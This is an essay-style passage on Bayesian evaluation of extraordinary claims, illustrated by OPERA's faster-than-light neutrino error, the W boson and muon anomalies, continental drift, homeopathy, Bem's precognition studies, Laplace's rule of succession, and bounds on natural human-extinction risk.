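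Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, found a problem with that reply within days. A neutrino moving faster than light would keep producing electron-positron pairs, losing about three quarters of its energy each time. This would happen faster at higher energies. At the speed OPERA reported, hardly any neutrinos could have reached Italy with more than 12.5 billion electronvolts (GeV), yet the beam's average energy was about 17 GeV and OPERA detected neutrinos above the 12.5 GeV limit. Cohen and Glashow also considered IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice, which had recorded neutrinos above 100,000 GeV. By the same reasoning, those could not have exceeded the speed of light by more than about one part in 100 billion. The effect would therefore have had to appear at OPERA's energies but not at the supernova's lower ones or IceCube's higher ones. Giving up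 the usual conservation of energy and momentum would also have avoided the argument, but this larger claim would have had an even lower prior.

OPERA's physicists then repeated the measurement with a different beam. CERN sent proton pulses only three nanoseconds long, so each neutrino had a definite starting time. The twenty neutrinos detected also arrived about 60 nanoseconds early, and according to *New Chance for Researches on Lorentz Violation* (2012), the significance of the main result rose to 6.2 sigma. The rerun ruled out a mistake in matching arrival times to long bursts, but not a timing fault at Gran Sasso, because OPERA used the same clock and cables as before.

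The fault was in the 8.3-kilometre optical fibre link that carried the GPS time signal from the surface to OPERA's underground clock. When the physicists remeasured the delay in this link in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. The cable was not connected properly, so less light reached the receiver and the electronics took longer to register each pulse. The underground clock therefore ran 73 nanoseconds late and stamped every neutrino with too early a time. The clock's oscillator also ran slightly fast, which partly cancelled this error because it could make a neutrino seem up to 74 nanoseconds late.

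The physicists could work out when the cable came loose. A few particles from cosmic rays travel almost horizontally through the mountain and cross OPERA and then another detector, LVD, 160 metres away. The time between the two detections had jumped by about 73 nanoseconds around August 2008 and jumped back when the physicists reconnected the cable in December 2011. So the fault had affected all the neutrino data from 2009 to 2011. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, give or take about 11, which is consistent with travelling at the speed of light.

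Meanwhile, another Gran Sasso experiment, ICARUS, had timed seven neutrinos from the rerun with its own timing system. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reports that they arrived 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with an error of about 10 nanoseconds. These seven neutrinos were better evidence about relativity than OPERA's 15,000. Suppose OPERA had persuaded someone that there was a 50% chance that neutrinos travel faster than light, and they gave ICARUS a 1% chance of a fault that would hide a real effect. The ICARUS result alone should have lowered their credence to about 1%.

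CERN provided another pulsed beam in May 2012. OPERA had improved its timing by then, and a second paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012), reported a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds with an error of about three. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reported a difference of 0.1 nanoseconds, with a similar error. The Borexino and LVD experiments had consistent results. CERN's research director said the outcome was "what we all expected deep down".

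### Should stranger claims need more sigmas?

Lyons thinks a uniform standard of five sigmas is too blunt. He proposes that the number should depend on how surprising a discovery would be, how much it would matter, how many places physicists have looked, and how vulnerable the search is to systematic errors. He offers the values to start a discussion, not as rigid rules. Some of them are:

| Search | Surprising? | Impact | Look-elsewhere effect | Sigmas |
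|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | No | Low | None | 3 |
| Anomaly in the muon's magnetism | Yes | High | None | 4 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Very high | Unknown mass | 5 |
| Fourth family of quarks and leptons | Yes | High | Unknown mass and decay | 6 |
| Supersymmetric partners of known particles | Yes | Very high | Very large | 7 |
| Gravitational waves | No | High | Enormous | 7 |
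| Faster-than-light neutrinos | Enormously | Enormous | None | More than 8 |

The low figure for single top quarks makes sense because the standard model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, predicted that top quarks would sometimes appear singly. Not finding them would have been surprising. Physicists treat the production of Higgs boson pairs similarly, and often accept three sigmas as evidence for it.

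A discovery's high impact is a reason to be cautious about announcing it, though not a reason to think it less probable. A mistaken announcement about relativity would do more harm than one about top quarks.

Demanding more than eight sigmas would not have protected against OPERA's loose cable. If the collaboration had gathered enough neutrinos and estimated its known errors closely enough to reach nine sigmas, the cable would still have been loose. Lyons mentions a more useful test, recommended by the physicist Bob Cousins. Physicists work out how much larger the systematic error would have to be to bring a result down to five sigmas, then judge whether an error that large is plausible. OPERA's systematic error would have had to grow only from 7.4 nanoseconds to about 10, and the loose cable alone introduced an error of 73 nanoseconds.

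### The W boson and the muon

In 2022 the CDF collaboration at Fermilab published the most precise measurement yet of the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. The value was 80,433.5 million electronvolts, about 0.1% more than the standard model predicts. *Status of the W boson mass* (2025) puts the discrepancy at 7.2 sigma. Many physicists wrote papers attributing it to unknown particles. CDF's claim was more modest than OPERA's, because hardly anyone thinks the standard model is complete.

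New particles could explain why CDF disagreed with the theory, but not easily why it disagreed with every other experiment that had measured the W boson's mass. *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) reported 80,360.2 MeV, in agreement with the standard model. Its error of 9.9 MeV is about the same as CDF's, and the two values differ by more than five sigmas.

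Physicists have largely sided with CMS. *Electroweak precision tests* (2025) leaves the CDF value out of its average, and *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data* (2026) uses a combination from May 2026 that includes five other experiments or groups of experiments but not CDF. The 2025 review cites the disagreement itself as its reason, not a fault like OPERA's cable. This is reasonable when several detectors agree against one, but if the other experiments share a mistaken assumption, leaving out the exception makes the mistake harder to notice. One assumption that could be mistaken is the theoretical model of how W bosons behave, which all these measurements rely on. *Electroweak physics and long-lived particles at LHCb* (2026) describes a new method that separates the measurement from the model, so that physicists can update the model later.

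From 2001, experiments at Brookhaven and then at Fermilab found the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, to be slightly stronger than the standard model seemed to allow. Fermilab's final result, in June 2025, was accurate to 127 parts per billion. The combined measurements differed by more than five sigmas from the prediction that theorists had agreed on in 2020. But a few days before Fermilab's result, the theorists had published a revised prediction that was higher and somewhat less precise, and the measurements differed from it by less than one sigma.

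In this case the error was in the prediction. To calculate the muon's magnetism, theorists need to know how much the strong nuclear force contributes. In 2020 they estimated this from experiments that collided electrons with positrons, and in 2025 they used supercomputer calculations instead. As in Dorling's example of the Moon's motion, physicists gave up an auxiliary assumption and kept the theory. But according to Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026), newer calculations that seem to settle the muon puzzle clash with other experimental results.

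### Anomalies that were real

Sometimes an anomaly remains after every check. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's oval orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. By 1882 the astronomer Simon Newcomb had put the excess at 43 arcseconds per century, or about an eightieth of a degree. Observational error was an unlikely explanation, because astronomers at many observatories had timed Mercury's passages across the Sun since the seventeenth century. They had used different telescopes and clocks, so no single fault could have affected all their measurements.

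Astronomers knew that the effect was real but not what caused it. Le Verrier proposed unseen matter near the Sun, perhaps a planet, which was sensible after his success with Neptune. Astronomers searched for the planet, which they called Vulcan, but never found it. Suppose someone in 1859 thought unseen matter ten times more probable than a failure of Newton's theory. If the searches had a 95% chance of finding such matter, their failure should have changed the odds to 2 to 1 against it. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity gave the extra 43 arcseconds without any adjustment.

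Beta decay was another real anomaly, but conservation of energy survived it. In this kind of radioactivity a nucleus emits an electron and turns into the nucleus of another element. If nothing else came out, conservation of energy would require all electrons from the same kind of nucleus to have the same energy. In 1914 James Chadwick found that their energies varied continuously. Possibly all the electrons started with the same energy and some lost part of it on the way out. Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this in 1927 by enclosing a radioactive source in a calorimeter, which would capture any lost energy as heat. The heat corresponded to the average energy of the emerging electrons, about a third of the maximum, so the rest really was missing. Their apparatus worked quite differently from Chadwick's, so an error common to both was unlikely.

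Niels Bohr was ready to conclude that energy is conserved only on average, not in each decay. In December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle without electric charge carries off the missing energy. Physicists had not tested energy conservation much inside the nucleus, and they had recently learned that other laws of classical physics fail inside atoms, so limiting credence in Bohr's idea to one in a million would have been too strict.

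Still, Pauli's proposal had the better prior. It conflicted only with the assumption that physicists already knew every particle emitted in beta decay, and they had no strong evidence for that assumption. The particle was unfamiliar, and Pauli feared that nobody would ever detect it, but an undetected particle without charge contradicted no experiment. In 1956 Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan detected the particle, now called the neutrino, whose speed OPERA later measured.

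### Unknown natural causes and claims of alien life

Physicists could accept the anomaly in beta decay as real while disagreeing about what caused it. Astronomers who search for alien life face the same problem. Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, imagine an astronomer who is certain that no known natural process can explain an observation. It might come from aliens, or from a natural process that nobody has discovered. If q is the probability that an undiscovered natural process is responsible, the odds on aliens are (1 − q)/q. For the odds to reach at least 10 to 1, q must be no more than 1/11, or about 9%. A better telescope can't help, because it only helps rule out known explanations.

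The condition has the same form as the limit that unrecognised faults set on the odds in the OPERA case, with unknown natural causes in place of faults. In both cases, more precise data can't raise the odds above a limit that depends on something the data don't measure.

Oxygen in a distant planet's atmosphere shows the difficulty. Astronomers once hoped it would be a good sign of life, but in the past decade or so they have found several ways for it to build up without life, and there are probably others. Oxygen and methane together would be harder to explain, but the oxygen could come from a lifeless planet and the methane from a moon that a telescope can't separate from it.

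Some radio signals are stronger evidence of aliens. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, explains that the atoms in any natural gas cloud move about, which spreads their radio emissions over a range of frequencies. A signal with a much narrower range must come from technology. This makes q small for unknown natural processes, but Kipping and Wright's alternatives to aliens also include life from Earth and its technology, and human transmitters constantly produce narrow signals. Astronomers therefore have to rule out interference before claiming a detection.

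Kipping and Wright go too far in concluding that searching is pointless if there is even a small chance that an unknown natural process could mislead the astronomer. Their own condition allows a 9% chance for odds of 10 to 1 on aliens, and they derive it by assuming that the observation is equally probable whether aliens or an unknown natural process caused it. That assumption suits an observation that is merely unexplained, such as an odd dip in a star's brightness. But aliens might send a radio signal encoding the first hundred prime numbers, and a natural process would almost never produce one. If such a signal were a million times more probable from aliens, even an astronomer who began with q at 99% should end with odds of about 10,000 to 1 on aliens, once she had ruled out a transmitter on Earth.

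## Absence of a known mechanism

Scientists can establish an effect without knowing what produces it. Astronomers knew for more than fifty years that Mercury's orbit was turning faster than Newton's theory predicted before Einstein explained why. But people often reject a claim because they can't see how it could work. This objection can mean three things, and some carry much more weight than others.

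The absence of a known mechanism may mean only that nobody knows of one. Doctors treated pain with aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body making prostaglandins, chemicals that make nerves more sensitive to pain. It may also mean that somebody proposed a mechanism and a calculation showed it to be too weak, as happened with Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents. Or it may mean that known laws rule out every possible mechanism, as the conservation of momentum does for the EmDrive, a thruster said to work without expelling propellant. The claim conflicts with an existing theory only in this last case, where it can be no more probable than the theory being wrong.

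### What ignorance of a mechanism is worth

Not knowing a mechanism counts against a claim only as far as we would expect to know it by now. Let k be the probability that scientists would have found the mechanism already if the claim were true. If the claim is false, there is no mechanism to find. The odds therefore fall by the same rule as for the unrecorded frozen rivers of Sumatra, with k in place of r:

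posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − k)

Suppose someone claims that a common drug raises blood pressure. Physiologists have studied blood pressure for over a century, so they might have found the mechanism of a real effect 90% of the time. If they have found none, the odds that the claim is true fall to a tenth of what they were, which lowers a credence of 50% to about 9%. Now suppose the claim is that a species of gut bacterium affects people's moods. This field is young, and researchers might have found the mechanism of a real effect only 20% of the time. If they have found none, the odds fall by only a fifth, which lowers a credence of 50% to about 44%.

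Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, apply similar reasoning to qi, the energy that acupuncturists say flows through channels in the body. If qi existed, it should have a biological mechanism and measurable effects, which they think medicine would surely have discovered by now. Gaps in the fossil record, by contrast, hardly count against evolution, because fossils form only in rare conditions and biologists would expect gaps even if evolution is true.

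A field's history gives a rough estimate of k, which nobody can measure directly. If pharmacologists found the mechanisms of nine out of ten confirmed drug effects within twenty years, then k is about 0.9 for an effect they have studied for that long. People who don't make this estimate tend to assume that if they don't know of a mechanism, the field doesn't either.

The formula also assumes that nobody accepts a mechanism for a false claim, but for centuries doctors explained the supposed benefits of bloodletting by the balance of the four humours. If researchers in a field find mechanisms for 90% of true claims and invent them for 50% of false ones, the lack of a mechanism cuts the odds on a claim only fivefold, and having one raises them by a factor of only 1.8.

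A refuted mechanism requires a different calculation. Let s be the probability that the proposed mechanism is responsible if the claim is true. Showing that this mechanism can't work multiplies the claim's odds by 1 − s. If the proposal was one guess among many, s is small and the odds barely change. If nobody can think of an alternative, that is only weak evidence that s is close to 1 when little is known about the subject.

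### Causes in medicine

The statistician Austin Bradford Hill's *The Environment and Disease* (1965) lists nine things to consider before concluding that one thing causes another, such as the strength of the association and whether different investigators have found it. One is plausibility, meaning that the suspected cause makes biological sense. Hill wrote that plausibility helps but is something "we cannot demand", because what seems plausible depends on the biology of the day. A prize-winning nineteenth-century essayist illustrated false causes with an example he thought obviously absurd, a ship's passenger who blamed his typhus on the vermin on other passengers' bodies. In 1909 Charles Nicolle showed that body lice spread typhus.

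Hill's best case is a nickel refinery in South Wales. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners, eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses between 1929 and 1938, when only a fraction of one death was expected from national death rates. Sixteen died of lung cancer, when one death was expected. All the excess deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes, and no man who joined after the refinery changed its methods in 1923 developed nasal cancer. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to accept that there was a grave industrial hazard. He was right, because evidence this strong easily outweighs a tenfold penalty for not knowing the mechanism.

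Hill distinguished a claim that biology can't yet explain from one that biology contradicts. Under the heading of coherence, he said that a causal claim should not seriously conflict with the generally known facts about a disease. He didn't make this an absolute rule, since he thought none of his nine considerations was indispensable.

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that causal claims in medicine rest on evidence of mechanisms as well as on statistics. Williamson (2019) restates the thesis in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*. Establishing such a claim, he says, normally requires showing both that the cause and effect are correlated and that some mechanism accounts for the correlation, because a real correlation can have other explanations, such as an unnoticed common cause. For example, two large studies found more of certain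 cancers among the heaviest users of mobile phones. The International Agency for Research on Cancer judged the evidence for a mechanism weak and, on Williamson's account, considered chance or bias the most likely explanation.

Jeremy Howick objects that doctors accepted aspirin, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation because of clinical comparisons, without knowing how they worked. Williamson replies that the thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. Enough good trials can provide that evidence by ruling out chance, bias and other explanations, provided nothing else suggests that there is no mechanism.

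This reply answers Howick, but it leaves the thesis much less demanding than it first sounds. If trials alone can show that a mechanism exists, not knowing what it is can't be a reason to reject a well-tested treatment. The requirement matters mainly when other evidence suggests that no mechanism exists. Williamson's example is a tongue-in-cheek trial by Leonard Leibovici. In 2000, someone prayed for a randomly chosen half of a group of patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. Those prayed for turned out to have had shorter fevers and hospital stays. Almost nobody concludes that the prayers worked, because any mechanism by which they could have worked would conflict with established science.

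Williamson thinks his approach handles such cases better than a Bayesian one, because critics can call a low prior subjective. But the claim that no mechanism could link a prayer to an earlier fever also relies on background knowledge, which critics can dispute too. A prior at least makes explicit how much weight that knowledge carries.

### Continental drift

Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, especially along the edges of their continental shelves. Belts of rock that end at one coast seem to continue on the other. Fossils of Mesosaurus, a small reptile that could hardly have swum across an ocean, appear only in southern Africa and South America. Ancient glaciers left scratched rock in India, Australia and other places that are now warm and far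 apart.

Most geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk beneath the sea. But measurements of gravity indicated that continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on the denser material below, so a land bridge could not have sunk. Many of the critics who demanded a mechanism from Wegener therefore relied on land bridges without having a mechanism for their sinking.

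The mechanisms Wegener proposed for continental drift were poor. He suggested that a weak force from the Earth's rotation pushed continents towards the equator and that the pull of the Moon and Sun dragged them westward. In *The Earth* (1924), the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too small. A tidal force strong enough to move continents would have stopped the Earth's rotation within about a year. Jeffreys also argued that the ocean floor was too strong for continents to plough through.

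This calculation ruled out the proposed forces but not others. Suppose a geologist in 1924 gave drift a credence of 20% and thought that, if it was real, there was an even chance that Wegener's forces were responsible. Jeffreys's result should have halved her odds on drift, leaving her credence at about 11%. If she had been 90% sure that only those forces could move continents, her credence should have fallen to about 2%. But geologists in 1924 had little reason to be so sure, because they had barely explored the ocean floor and knew the Earth's interior mainly from earthquake waves.

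Arthur Holmes soon proposed a better mechanism, which he published in 1931. Radioactive heat could keep the rock of the mantle circulating very slowly, like soup warmed from below. The currents could carry the continents along, so the continents wouldn't have to plough through anything. Perry had already argued, against Kelvin, that solid rock could flow this slowly. Jeffreys thought the idea wasn't inherently impossible, but that the conditions it needed would be something of a fluke. Holmes warned in a later textbook that ideas invented to fit a problem have no scientific value until independent evidence supports them.

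That evidence came mostly from the sea floor. In the early 1960s Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews saw how to test this. Volcanic rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field reverses from time to time, so a spreading floor should carry matching magnetic stripes on either side of each ridge. By 1966 a survey in the South Pacific had revealed an almost perfectly symmetrical pattern. Drilling in the Atlantic then showed that the floor was older farther from the ridge. If the stripes were 1,000 times more probable on a spreading floor than on a fixed one, they should have raised a geologist's credence to about 95%, even if it had dropped to 2%.

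Geologists accepted that continents move before they agreed on what moves them. They still debate how much of the motion comes from sinking slabs of ocean floor, which pull the rest of the plate behind them, and how much comes from currents in the mantle below.

Jeffreys was right to reject Wegener's forces, and many geologists of the 1920s reasonably withheld belief in drift itself. Some of Wegener's evidence was bad, including measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving by metres a year, hundreds of times too fast. But it was unreasonable to call drift impossible, because the failure of two suggested forces didn't rule out all others. That claim became even harder to defend after Holmes's proposal. Jeffreys rejected drift until he died in 1989, long after the evidence had made his position untenable.

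### Homeopathy

Homeopathy also lacks a mechanism, and its case is worse because many of its remedies almost certainly contain none of the original substance. Samuel Hahnemann, a German doctor, taught from 1796 that a substance which causes symptoms in healthy people can cure similar symptoms in the sick, and that repeatedly diluting and shaking it makes it more powerful. A common strength, 30C, means diluting the substance a hundredfold, thirty times in a row. A glass of the original substance might contain 10²⁵ molecules. After thirty dilutions, the chance that a glass of the product contains even one of them is about 1 in 10³⁵.

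Any effect of the missing substance would therefore have to come from something it left behind in the water. Homeopaths have suggested that water keeps a memory of what was dissolved in it, but the arrangement of molecules in liquid water changes within about a trillionth of a second. The memory would also have to survive after the water dried on a sugar pill, and include the remedy but none of the impurities the water had ever touched. Such a remedy contradicts a great deal of well-tested chemistry, whereas an unknown force in the Earth's interior contradicted nothing that geologists had tested.

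This objection applies only to the claim that highly diluted remedies do more than identical-looking placebos. Some less diluted remedies contain measurable amounts of the substance. Patients may feel better after any consultation, because they expect to or because most minor illnesses pass.

Williamson points out that all the published trials of some homeopathic treatments are positive. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if researchers tested 200 useless remedies once each, about five would beat a placebo at the usual significance level by chance. In 1988 the immunologist Jacques Benveniste reported in *Nature* that an antibody solution still affected human blood cells after being diluted until no antibody molecules remained. The journal's editor then visited the laboratory with two investigators, and the effect disappeared when the experimenters didn't know which tubes had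 held antibodies.

### Bem's precognition experiments

In *Feeling the Future*, the psychologist Daryl Bem (2011) reported nine experiments, with over 1,000 participants, on whether future events affect what people do now. In the first, 100 Cornell students were each shown two curtains on a screen 36 times and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after the student had guessed. By chance, students would be right half the time, and for most pictures they were. For erotic pictures they were right 53.1% of the time, a result that would happen by chance about 1% of the time. Eight of the nine experiments gave significant results, and Bem put the probability of getting the combined result by chance at about one in 75 billion.

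Bem agreed that psychologists had no theory to explain such effects. He thought this justified asking for extraordinary evidence but not rejecting all evidence in advance, because scientists have usually discovered phenomena before explaining them.

*Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, a critical response by Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), gave two reasons for a very low prior. The first was that nobody knows of an organ or a process in the brain that could detect the future, and natural selection should have spread such a useful ability widely. The second was that casinos make money. A gambler who started with 100 euros, bet ten at a time and could foresee the colour at roulette 53.1% of the time would have a 48.6% chance of reaching a million before going broke.

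For illustration, they set the prior at 10⁻²⁰. A flawless experiment whose results were 19 times more probable if precognition exists than if it doesn't would raise the probability only to 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹. It would take sixteen such experiments, with no shared errors, to make precognition more likely than not.

The lack of a known mechanism can't justify a prior that low. Even if biologists had a 99.9% chance of finding the mechanism if precognition existed, their failure to find it cuts the odds only a thousandfold. The casinos' profits might cut the odds by another factor of a thousand, though they are weaker evidence against an ability that works only with erotic pictures. Someone who began at 50% would then be at about one in a million. Going much lower requires great confidence that physics rules out precognition, and hardly anyone can be sure of that to twenty decimal places. A prior of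 one in a million is low enough anyway, because one experiment of the kind described would raise it only to about one in 50,000.

Wagenmakers and colleagues also argued that Bem's experiments were far from flawless. He had tested several kinds of picture and might have offered a different explanation if another kind had produced a result. When they reanalysed his data, they found weak evidence or none. In *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, Bem, Utts and Johnson replied that the reanalysis assumed an unrealistic distribution of possible effects, and that a more reasonable one gave strong evidence for precognition. This dispute concerned how large the effect would probably be if it existed, not the prior probability of 10⁻²⁰. The expected size matters because a small observed effect is poor evidence for a hypothesis that predicts large ones.

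New experiments were more informative than new analyses. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, repeated one of Bem's memory experiments three times and found no effect. Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues (2016), in *Feeling the future*, combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and reported an overall effect, but combining studies doesn't remove biases they share. A panel of 15 believers in Bem's interpretation and 14 sceptics then agreed on the design of a new study. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) reports that study, in which software sent each guess straight to a public archive so that nobody could alter or drop data unnoticed. In 37,836 trials with erotic pictures, participants were right 49.89% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

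*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) then reported three online studies that were at least as large, with success rates of 49.48%, 49.65% and 50.07%. In the last study, which had 217,800 trials, a success rate of 53.1% would have been more than 25 standard errors above chance. The 49.65% rate was significantly below chance, but the last study didn't reproduce that effect, and the researchers think a false positive is the more plausible explanation.

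Believers in precognition could read the low score as a sign that participants were avoiding the pictures. They have also blamed failed replications on the experimenter's own psychic powers. Such explanations show another problem with having no known mechanism. A theory of how precognition works might predict when scores should be high, low or at chance. Without one, believers can explain any score, so any given score provides little support for precognition.

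### Does physics exclude precognition?

In 2018 the psychologist Etzel Cardeña reviewed the evidence for telepathy, precognition and similar effects, known collectively as psi. He covered more than 750 studies and, according to the British Psychological Society, judged the evidence comparable to that for established phenomena in psychology. He also suggested that some theories in physics might accommodate psi. Arthur Reber and James Alcock summarised their case against him in *Why parapsychological claims cannot be true*. As Cardeña quotes them, they held that the laws of physics make psi impossible and that the data are therefore "necessarily flawed".

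Reber and Alcock go too far when they call a claim impossible because it would break the laws of physics. Taken literally, "impossible" means a prior of zero, but physicists have had to revise laws before. NeuroLogica Blog, which is also critical of Cardeña, takes the better position that such a claim deserves extreme scepticism but isn't impossible.

Cardeña's suggestion doesn't help the case for precognition much, though. Wagenmakers and colleagues remark that being consistent with physics doesn't make a claim true, and that there is still no account of how a future event would affect perception in the past. The usual candidate is quantum entanglement, in which measurements on distant particles show correlations that classical physics can't explain. But as Walleczek and colleagues explain, these correlations can't be used to send a signal under quantum theory, even in interpretations where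 causes can run backward in time. A student who guessed better because of a picture the computer had not yet chosen would be receiving such a signal. Entanglement is therefore a refuted mechanism for precognition, and there is no obvious replacement in known physics.

Bem's result now looks improbable even to someone who rejects this argument from physics. Suppose she thought in 2011 that his first experiment had a 10% chance of having found a real effect of about the size he reported. If she allows a 1% chance that a fault in the study by Kekecs and colleagues would hide such an effect, that study's result alone should lower her credence to about 0.1%.

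## Lack of precedent

Casino profits are evidence against precognition because gamblers have placed vast numbers of bets without any sign that they can foresee the results. People often reject a prediction on the similar grounds that nothing like it has ever happened. The strength of such evidence depends on how long the record is and whether the event could have happened during that time.

### What a clean record supports

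Suppose a factory has run for 1,000 days without a fire. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability for a fire tomorrow. It assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of a fire, p, and at the start it treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally probable. For a given p, the chance of n days without a fire is (1 − p)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of p. For n + 1 days the average is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), the probability that a run of n safe days will last one more day. The probability of a fire on the next day is what remains:

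P(fire on the next day) = 1/(n + 2)

After 1,000 safe days, that is 1 in 1,002. The same method gives the probability of at least one fire in the next k days:

P(fire within k days) = k/(n + k + 1)

The record makes a fire tomorrow very improbable, but the probability of at least one in the next 1,000 days, the time it would take the record to double in length, is 1,000/2,001, or about 50%. A lack of precedent is therefore a much better argument against an event happening tomorrow than against it happening in the next few years.

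Statisticians also use the rule of three, which needs no prior. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, a chance per trial above about 3/n fits the record badly, because it would produce no events less than 5% of the time. For the factory, this threshold is a daily chance of about 0.3%. Someone with strong independent reasons to expect fires could still reasonably believe in a higher chance, so the rule doesn't mean that everyone should be 95% sure the chance is lower.

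The rule of succession depends on a prior, which largely determines the estimate when the record is short. On the factory's first day, for example, the rule gives a 50% chance of fire, which is implausibly high.

### Price's reply to Hume

Richard Price used this kind of reasoning in a 1767 reply to Hume, which Earman reprints. Price denied that a million identical throws of a solid make the same result certain on the next throw. He also made the stronger claim that they don't make it even slightly probable that the solid will never show another face. The formula for k future trials supports this claim, since the probability of at least one different result, k/(n + k + 1), approaches 1 as k grows.

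But Earman points out that this follows from the prior. If all values of p are equally probable, the single value p = 0, at which the event never happens, has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Suppose someone instead gives a credence of one half to p = 0 and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining values. After a million throws without an exception, her credence that the next throw will be an exception is about one in a trillion, and her credence that there will ever be one is about one in a million. Price was right that a clean record can't make a law certain, but it can make a law probable if the law's prior credence is above zero.

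Price also argued that an event's improbability does not weaken testimony for it. He said that if a newspaper is right about uncommon events two times in three, then six of nine such reports are true, however uncommon the events are. This is correct, but only because the two-in-three figure already describes the newspaper's reports of uncommon events. He was wrong to extend the argument to a witness who mistakes the colour of a ball one time in ten, and to say that this witness's report of the only black ball among 100 is 90% likely to be true. Laplace's example of the box of balls shows why this is wrong if the witness makes mistakes equally often with both colours.

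*A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (Palonen, 2016) gives a more careful argument for taking reports of rare events seriously. Most of our records are testimony. If 1,000 people all report the common event, this shows that the uncommon one is rare, but also that witnesses seldom make mistakes, since mistakes would have produced some false reports of the uncommon event. Palonen starts with no firm view of how often the uncommon event happens or how often witnesses are wrong, assuming only that they are wrong at most 20% of the time. As the number of ordinary reports grows, his estimates of both rates fall together, and a single report of the uncommon event ends up about 50% likely to be true. Three known false reports reduce this figure to roughly 20%, and extending his calculation to fifty gives about 2%.

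The result assumes, first, that people misreport common and uncommon events equally often. But a thousand people correctly saying that they saw no ghost last night tells us little about how often reports of ghosts are true. The result also assumes that we are certain the uncommon event is possible. If our credence that it is possible is only one half, then after 1,000 ordinary reports a single contrary report is only about 0.1% likely to be true, instead of 50%. Palonen's baseline therefore suits a rare event of a known type, such as a lottery win, better than an exception to a law of nature.

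### Whether the cause was present

The formulas for the factory assume that every day carried the same risk. Suppose the factory switched to a flammable solvent 20 days ago. The 1,000 days still show that its wiring and heaters seldom start fires, but only the last 20 provide evidence about solvent fires. By the rule of three, those 20 days rule out only a daily chance of a solvent fire above about 15%. If the factory instead switches tomorrow, its record contains no information about solvent fires.

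Mayer illustrates the same mistake in *Hume's Fallacy* with a story adapted from Bertrand Russell. A turkey has lived comfortably on a farm for hundreds of days and expects to wake up tomorrow, but tomorrow is Thanksgiving and the farmer has been raising it for dinner. The turkey's record of daily feeding is long and accurate, but it would be the same whether the farmer planned to eat the turkey at Thanksgiving or kept it as a pet, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 between these two hypotheses.

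A lack of precedent is evidence against an event only to the extent that the causes that would produce it were present during the period observed. If those causes did not exist, the lack of precedent doesn't change the odds at all, much as a Sumatran's experience of warm rivers is hardly evidence about whether rivers freeze in Muscovy.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, show how much a long record can establish when its causes were present throughout. They wanted to know how likely natural causes are to wipe out humanity in a given year. Listing the causes wouldn't be enough, because the list might leave out something unknown. Instead, they used the fact that our species has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the probability of surviving t years is:

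P(survival for t years) = e^(−μt)

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" uses our survival for 200,000 years to limit the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. It rules out a risk above 1 in 14,000 with near certainty, because at that risk, surviving so long would be about a million times less probable than at a negligible risk. It rules out a risk above 1 in 87,000 with modest confidence, because survival would then be at least ten times less probable. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, tightens the second limit to 1 in 870,000. These limits include natural causes that nobody has identified, because those causes could also have killed us during that time.

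Humanity's long survival puts an upper limit only on risks that have stayed constant or fallen. If the yearly risk is a + b, where a comes from natural causes and b comes from a cause that appears for the first time this year, the chance of surviving the past 200,000 years was e^(−200,000a). That expression doesn't contain b, so every value of b fits the record equally well, and the record is no evidence that the new risk is small.

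Humanity has survived for about 81 years since nuclear weapons were first built in 1945. That record rules out only yearly risks of extinction from them above about 3.6%, a limit hundreds of times weaker than those on natural causes.

The older record is still useful evidence when modern conditions make an old danger worse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider the claim that the yearly chance of a natural disease causing human extinction is above 1 in 1,000. Our ancestors also faced diseases, so anyone who makes this claim has to explain how air travel and other modern conditions made the danger at least 14 times greater, and perhaps 870 times greater.

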